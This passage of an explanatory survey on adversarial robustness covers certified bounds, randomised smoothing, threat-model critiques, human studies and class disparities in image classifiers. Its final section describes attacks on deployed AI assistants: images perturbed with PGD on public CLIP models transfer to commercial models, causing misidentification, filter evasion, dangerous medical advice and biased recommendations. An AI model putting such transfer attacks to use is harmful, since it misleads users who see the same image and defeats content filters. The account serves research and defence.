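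On MNIST, the close agreement depended on Square Attack. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* reports that Square Attack alone reduced accuracy to 93.97%, compared with 94.88% for targeted Auto-PGD, the best gradient-based attack, and 96.84% for FAB. Using only targeted Auto-PGD would have overestimated robust accuracy by at least 0.92 points, even though the model was designed to be easy to verify.

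The CIFAR-10 model's proof comes with a large loss of accuracy. The model misclassifies more than half of the unaltered photographs, whereas the leading model on RobustBench misclassifies about 6%. Of the images the CIFAR-10 model classifies correctly, 72% have a proof. The RobustBench leader withstands AutoAttack on 79% of the images it classifies correctly, but none of them has a proof.

These close agreements don't carry over to the top-ranked models. Training for narrow bounds limits how much the network's output can vary within the ball, which probably also makes the remaining adversarial examples easier to find.

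### Certified training in 2026

Researchers are still trying to reduce the loss of accuracy. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) trains a network with guidance from a second network, the teacher. It reports clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, so readers can see both bounds for the same model. Its tests include CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and the teacher and student are both seven-layer convolutional networks.

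*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) also uses a teacher, one that withstands attacks but has no proofs. It leaves out CIFAR-10 at 8/255 when it compares the gains of recent methods for ReLU networks, because a different approach clearly leads there. That approach builds networks with a known Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the output can change. If no logit can change by more than $L$ times the largest change to any colour value, the margin can fall by at most $2L\varepsilon$. An image is then safe whenever

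$$m > 2L\varepsilon .$$

For $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 8/255$, any correctly classified image with a margin above 0.063 has a certificate. Checking this takes one forward pass, with no intervals or case splitting. It is hard to train a network that satisfies such a strict limit and still separates the classes by a wide enough margin.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can certify large networks because it doesn't analyse their internal computations. It adds random Gaussian noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has probability $p > 0.5$ under noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, it can't change within an ℓ2 distance of

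$$R = \sigma\, \Phi^{-1}(p),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For $\sigma = 0.25$, an answer that wins on 99% of noisy copies has a certified radius of 0.58. To cover RobustBench's ℓ2 budget of 0.5, it must win on at least 97.7%.

The guarantee applies to the combined vote, not the underlying network. It is also probabilistic, because the verifier has to estimate $p$ from a finite number of noisy copies.

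The method works poorly for the usual ℓ∞ budget. An attacker who changes all 3,072 colour values by 8/255 moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. At $\sigma = 0.25$, certifying a radius that large would require the classifier to give the same answer on all but about two in a trillion noisy copies. At $\sigma = 1$, agreement on 96% of copies would be enough, but the noise's standard deviation would equal the full range from black to white, and a classifier could recognise little in the image.

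### Why the leaders have no useful lower bound

Croce and colleagues left certified accuracy out of RobustBench because certification methods often greatly underestimate robustness, especially for networks that weren't trained for certification. The leading networks were trained on adversarial examples, which doesn't penalize wide interval bounds.

Interval bounds get looser with depth. If the absolute weights into each unit add up to 10 and the ReLU units don't cut off any part of the ranges, each layer makes the ranges ten times wider. An initial half-width of 8/255 then grows to more than 3,000 after five layers, and the record CIFAR-10 network has 94 layers. In the real network, positive and negative contributions largely cancel, but interval bounds are calculated from the worst combination at every unit.

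Splitting into cases doesn't make the proof feasible for a network this large, because each undecided unit can double the number of cases, and the network's first wide layers have about 262,000 units each.

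## What a small pixel budget leaves out (2018–2026)

Even an exact figure for the robust accuracy of the leading CIFAR-10 network would cover only changes of up to 8/255 per colour value, and an attacker outside a laboratory may be free to change an image much more. The calculation would also label every image within that limit of a frog picture as a frog, even if people saw something else in it.

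### What real attackers need to preserve

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that well over fifty papers on defences used the same rules, under which the attacker receives a random test image and may alter it only within a small norm ball. They then looked for real attackers who would have to obey such rules.

| What the attacker has to preserve | Example |
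|---|---|
| The content of a given image or video | Streaming a pirated boxing match past a copyright detector |
| An innocent appearance | Wearing a disguise past face recognition while guards watch |
| A payload | Sending spam that still carries its advertisement |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |
| An image that nobody can tell from the original | No convincing example found |

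Many papers on defences mention an attacker who alters a stop sign so slightly that only a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light. Self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind sometimes blows them over.

Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change under any of the usual norms.

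Gilmer and colleagues tested the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, whose ℓ∞ robustness had held up well, on changes that were far outside the ℓ∞ ball but left the digits readable. When they altered the background freely and left the digit alone, accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle fooled the network after a median of six tries, without access to its weights. These results don't contradict the network's robust accuracy, which is measured only on changes inside the ball.

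An attacker may not need to change an image at all. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary images and waits for a mistake. The leading CIFAR-10 network misclassifies 6.32% of clean images, so an attacker who submits ten random images has a 48% chance of getting at least one error. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this attack easier.

### Why researchers kept the small ball

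Goodfellow was one of Gilmer's co-authors, and parts of the paper set out his separate view. He and his colleagues had meant small perturbations as a toy problem that was easy to evaluate and whose solution might carry over to harder ones. Evaluation is easier inside a small enough ball because the original label should still apply, so nobody has to label the millions of pictures that an attack produces by hand. Gilmer and colleagues replied that the solutions hadn't carried over, because the best defences trained directly for the test and seemed not to withstand other kinds of attack.

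Goodfellow also suggested choosing between models according to how often attackers will be present. If they supply a fraction $q$ of the inputs, the expected accuracy is

$$(1 - q) \times \text{clean accuracy} + q \times \text{robust accuracy}.$$

RobustBench lists an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. The leading robust network has 93.68% clean accuracy and at most 73.71% robust accuracy. If its robust accuracy is 73.71%, the robust network has higher overall accuracy once attacks make up more than about 1.5% of inputs. Against an ordinary network with perfect clean accuracy, the threshold would be about 8%. The calculation favours robust training, but it assumes that attackers stay within the pixel budget.

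Croce and colleagues call robustness to small perturbations "necessary but not sufficient". It is necessary against someone who can edit an image file freely, because that person can also make small edits. The argument for necessity is weaker for an attacker who can knock over a stop sign but can't control what the camera records to within 8/255. Croce and colleagues consider attacks with small perturbations realistic where people submit images in digital form, and they warn that a good leaderboard score doesn't guarantee safety in use.

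### Changes that alter what the picture shows

The ball is a fair test only if the correct label stays the same throughout it. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, studied what happens when it doesn't. For an image $x$, let

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\delta\| : \text{people give } x + \delta \text{ a different class from } x\}.$$

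If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*(x)$, a network can be robust within it and still change its answer under larger alterations that people would ignore. If the budget is larger, the ball contains a picture that people assign to another class, and a network that is robust over the whole ball must get it wrong. Tramèr and colleagues call such a picture an invariance adversarial example because the network's answer stays the same even though the class people assign has changed.

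They illustrate the difficulty with a photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple is a change of ℓ2 length 19, and random noise of the same length is imperceptible, so no single ℓ2 budget can include all the harmless noise and exclude the pineapple. Constructing a distance measure that always places pictures of the same class closer together than pictures of different classes is as hard as solving the classification task, because one could use it to classify any picture by finding its nearest labelled neighbour.

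Tramèr and colleagues altered MNIST digits in two ways. A program searched for the most similar training digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts, and used it to change the original within the budget. One of the researchers also edited digits by hand. Forty people then labelled the altered digits, and an alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

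| ℓ∞ budget | Made by the program | Made by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Zhang and colleagues had trained a network with a proof that at least 87% of its answers on the test set stay correct under any change of up to 0.4. On the program's 100 digits at that budget, the network's answers matched the original labels 96% of the time but matched the people's labels only 63% of the time. On the digits made by hand, its answers matched the people's labels 12% of the time. The proof is sound, but it guarantees only that the network's answer stays the same, and the right answer had changed for many of these digits.

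Robust training made networks more likely to miss a change in an image's correct label. When people altered digits within a pixel budget of 0.3 so that the correct label changed, an undefended network gave the new label 33% of the time, while a network trained with PGD at that budget never did.

MNIST budgets are about ten times the one usually used for CIFAR-10, so these results don't show that 8/255 is too large. Tramèr and colleagues cited a study in which changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and they worried mainly about defences designed for 32/255. Four years later, a study of the leading CIFAR-10 network found the same problem at 8/255.

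### A forecast ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, wanted to know whether more computation would solve CIFAR-10. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images, and fitted the loss with the formula

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

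where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

Image quality matters too, so they let $B$ and $E$ depend on the FID of the synthetic images, which measures how much those images differ statistically from real ones and is zero when there is no difference. They fitted the main constants to 40 training runs with one image generator and the quality terms to runs with three others. The formula then predicted the loss accurately for two generators left out of the fit.

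According to the fit, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good, and the previous record holder was too large for its dataset. A network with 79 million parameters, trained with the same amount of computation, reached 71.59% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the old record holder, which had 267 million. A larger run took first place on the leaderboard.

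For perfect synthetic images, Bartoldson and colleagues fit an $E$ of 0.48, which they convert to a robust accuracy of about 90%. A more complicated formula gives 0.52. They estimate that reaching human performance would take about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading GPUs of the time.

The estimate is a very long extrapolation. By Bartoldson and colleagues' own formula, the largest run in the main fit took about $2.5 \times 10^{20}$ operations, and the estimate is for four billion times as many. The best synthetic images had an FID of 1.65, and nobody has trained on images with an FID of zero. The fit also covers only one family of networks and one training method, so the ceiling is best read as a forecast for WideResNets trained as they were in 2024. Bartoldson and colleagues say that better algorithms could reduce the compute needed.

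### People looking at attacked images

Bartoldson and colleagues then asked whether flaws in the network caused the remaining errors. Under AutoAttack, their best network misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images and then the clean ones, and GPT-4 also labelled the attacked versions. The last column is based on the assumption that the people and GPT-4 would have labelled the other 7,371 images correctly.

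| Classifier | Correct on the 2,629 attacked images | Correct on all 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The network | 0% | 73.71% |
| GPT-4 | 44.12% | 85.31% |
| Average of three people | about 64% | 90.46% |

People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on their clean versions, and each person's accuracy fell by at least 21%. Bartoldson and colleagues counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers classified it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. That left 727 invalid images. In 39% of these, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, and the picture often clearly showed an object of the wrong class. In the rest, the object was unclear.

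The network may give a sensible answer on such an image and still be marked wrong. Without the 727 images, its accuracy rises from 73.71% to 79.49%, and estimated human accuracy rises from 90.46% to 96.46%.

The human figure of 90.46% is close to the forecast ceiling, and Bartoldson and colleagues treat the agreement as support for both. But the attack does not cause all of the human error, because a 32 × 32 photograph can be hard to read even when unaltered. Judging from the figures, people also mislabelled between a tenth and a sixth of the clean versions, which accounts for 3 to 4 of the 9.5 points of error.

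The corrected score of 79.49% may overstate the network's robustness. AutoAttack stops at the first image that fools the network. If people can't recognise that image, it is removed from the test, but the same ball may still contain another image that fools the network and that people would label correctly. Checking this would require an attack that searches only among valid images, and Bartoldson and colleagues call for research on such attacks.

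Three labellers from the same laboratory are also a small sample, as the researchers acknowledge. The pictures were designed to fool the network rather than people, so an attack aimed at human vision might mislead people more often.

*A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) adds two examples within the same budget. One attack made a defended network classify a house as a road, and another made it classify the sea as a mountain. A lecture audience, choosing from a short list of classes, mostly agreed with the network. Two pictures chosen by the designer of the defence can't show how common such cases are.

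Fort mainly examined an attack that accidentally exceeded the pixel budget. The attack ran PGD in up to 20 rounds and measured each round's limit from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The change grew from 8/255 to about 16/255 in the second round and could reach 160/255. Accuracy on these images isn't an upper bound on robust accuracy at 8/255, so evaluators need to check the final images against the originals.

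### How far robust networks agree with people

Two studies from 2026 found large differences between networks and people on pictures far from the test photographs, even though the best networks had seemed nearly as good as people in the human test.

*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* describes a search that starts from random noise and follows the gradient until a network gives one class a probability above 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, while real photographs of a class vary in about 10 by the same measure. The network therefore confidently classifies as cats a vast number of images that no person would. Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted a narrower range of images, but even the most robust accepted a far wider range than people do.

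Pictures that look like noise are an unusual test. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used recognisable pictures instead in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*. They took four robust ImageNet networks, whose accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42.2% to 62.3%, and searched an image generator's outputs for pictures that two of the networks confidently assigned to different classes. For each of the 1,008 pictures, ten people chose between the two classes.

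Each of the four networks agreed with people on between 48.6% and 51.3% of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. The average had to be 50% because every choice agrees with exactly one of the two networks. A network with human-like categories would have done clearly better than the rest, but none of the four did. Other people's majority vote predicted a person's choice at least 85% of the time.

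Seventeen other networks from RobustBench give a fairer comparison because they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Reznik and colleagues found no significant link between a network's accuracy under PGD and its agreement with people, though with only 17 networks they could have missed a weak one.

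### Larger budgets, other norms and ordinary damage

Training against one small change often gives little protection against a slightly different one. Durgule's network lost most of its robustness when the budget doubled, and so did the MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues when the limit switched from ℓ∞ to ℓ2. Tramèr and colleagues point out that robustness stops near the training budget, while excessive invariance continues past it. A network trained at 0.2 was already worse than an undefended one on digits whose meaning had changed at 0.3 or more.

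They also trained MNIST networks on digits that an attacker first rotated and shifted slightly and then altered within an ℓ∞ ball. Robustness to the combination became harder to achieve as the ball grew. Including the rotations and shifts made the networks agree with people more often on the altered digits, but networks trained with a large ball still agreed with people less often than an undefended network did.

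The evidence is mixed for other kinds of perturbations. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 networks with changes to an image's structure but not with changes to its colours. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) calls it an open question whether robustness to small changes extends to large ones that leave the label the same.

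Robust networks do better on accidentally damaged images. Croce and colleagues tested models from RobustBench on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the CIFAR-10 test photographs with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity. They also used CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected test set, and CINIC-10, whose images come from a different source. Models with higher robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to have higher ordinary accuracy on all three. On CIFAR-10-C, robust models often beat the ordinary model by a wide margin, especially those trained against ℓ2 attacks.

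Part of this correlation probably has nothing to do with robustness, because the models with higher robust accuracy often had higher clean accuracy too. Croce and colleagues tested robustness more directly by running AutoAttack on the shifted datasets at the usual budgets. The models that were most robust on CIFAR-10 were generally the most robust there too. Leaderboard rankings therefore seem to hold for new photographs, as long as the attack stays the same.

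The models' confidence was less reliable. Most of the ℓ∞ models were underconfident, meaning they were right more often than their probabilities implied. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 21 percentage points, compared with 4 for an ordinary network. Rescaling the logits closed most of the gap. Underconfidence matters to anyone who uses low confidence to decide which images a person should check.

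### The deer problem

An average over the test set can hide a class that is easy to attack. A model with 70% robust accuracy on each of CIFAR-10's ten classes would have the same average as one with 75% on nine classes and 25% on deer.

Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy varied widely between classes in the ℓ∞ models on their leaderboard. It mostly followed clean accuracy, but accuracy on deer fell much more under attack than clean accuracy would suggest. Models trained and tested under ℓ2 limits didn't show this extra drop, so hard photographs alone don't explain it. Croce and colleagues suggest that the features the networks use for deer are particularly sensitive to ℓ∞ changes.

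They summarised the unevenness by dividing the standard deviation of the ten class accuracies by their average. This ratio is 0 for the first model in the example above and $15/70 \approx 0.21$ for the second. Among the leaderboard models it fell steadily as robust accuracy rose, and Croce and colleagues concluded that better robustness reduces the disparities. Some of that fall comes from the rising average rather than from smaller gaps between the classes. If the standard deviation stays at 15 points while the average rises from 50% to 70%, the ratio drops from 0.30 to 0.21. Training methods also matter, since models trained with MART were noticeably more uneven than others with a similar robust accuracy of around 57%.

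Figures for single classes are less precise than the overall figure because each class has only 1,000 test images. At 70% accuracy, the 95% margin of error for a class is about ±2.8 points. Deer score low in many models, but a gap of two or three points between classes in one model could be chance.

Average accuracy over all images also doesn't measure how much an attacker gains by choosing the photograph. With five random photographs to choose from, an attacker using AutoAttack has a 78% chance of fooling the leading CIFAR-10 network on at least one. If the attacker can use a photograph of a deer, the network's average accuracy on attacked deer images matters more than its overall average.

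### Attacks on deployed image-reading systems

In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues couldn't find a convincing case in which an attacker needs a change that nobody can see, but by 2026 the use of AI assistants had created one. People now ask assistants whether a news photograph is real or which of several products to buy, and they look at the same picture that the assistant receives. An attacker who wants the assistant to answer as if it had been given a different image needs the change to be invisible, because users who noticed it would have reason to doubt the answer.

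In May 2026, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reported adversarial attacks on six deployed models, including versions of GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 and Grok 4.2. The attackers had no access to these models' weights, so they ran ordinary PGD on several public CLIP models, which match images with text. The altered images fooled the deployed models too. Success rates ranged from 22% to 100% in hundreds of attempts to make the models misidentify people or to get forbidden images past content filters. Other attacks made the models give dangerous medical advice, biased product recommendations and false claims about news.

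Training a model to refuse harmful requests doesn't help much here, because the model's answer accurately reflects what it perceives. The same paper notes that earlier attacks of this sort transferred fairly consistently from public models to commercial ones, while images designed to make a model ignore its safety rules transferred unreliably.

A leaderboard score applies only to the weights that were tested, so it can't predict these success rates. RobustBench tests classifiers trained on CIFAR or ImageNet, and none of its entries is a commercial assistant. It also counts any wrong label as a successful attack, while the attacks on assistants had to make the assistant misperceive the image in a particular way and give a useful answer in free text. That is a harder goal, and the attackers knew less about their target than a white-box attacker does.

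In other respects the attackers had more freedom. They could choose both the picture people see and the one the model should perceive, and in some cases they wrote the question as well. The alteration only had to escape an observer's notice, and no fixed ε captures that limit. An attacker can also test pictures privately and publish only one that works. At a success rate of 22% per picture, five independent attempts would give a 71% chance of at least one success.
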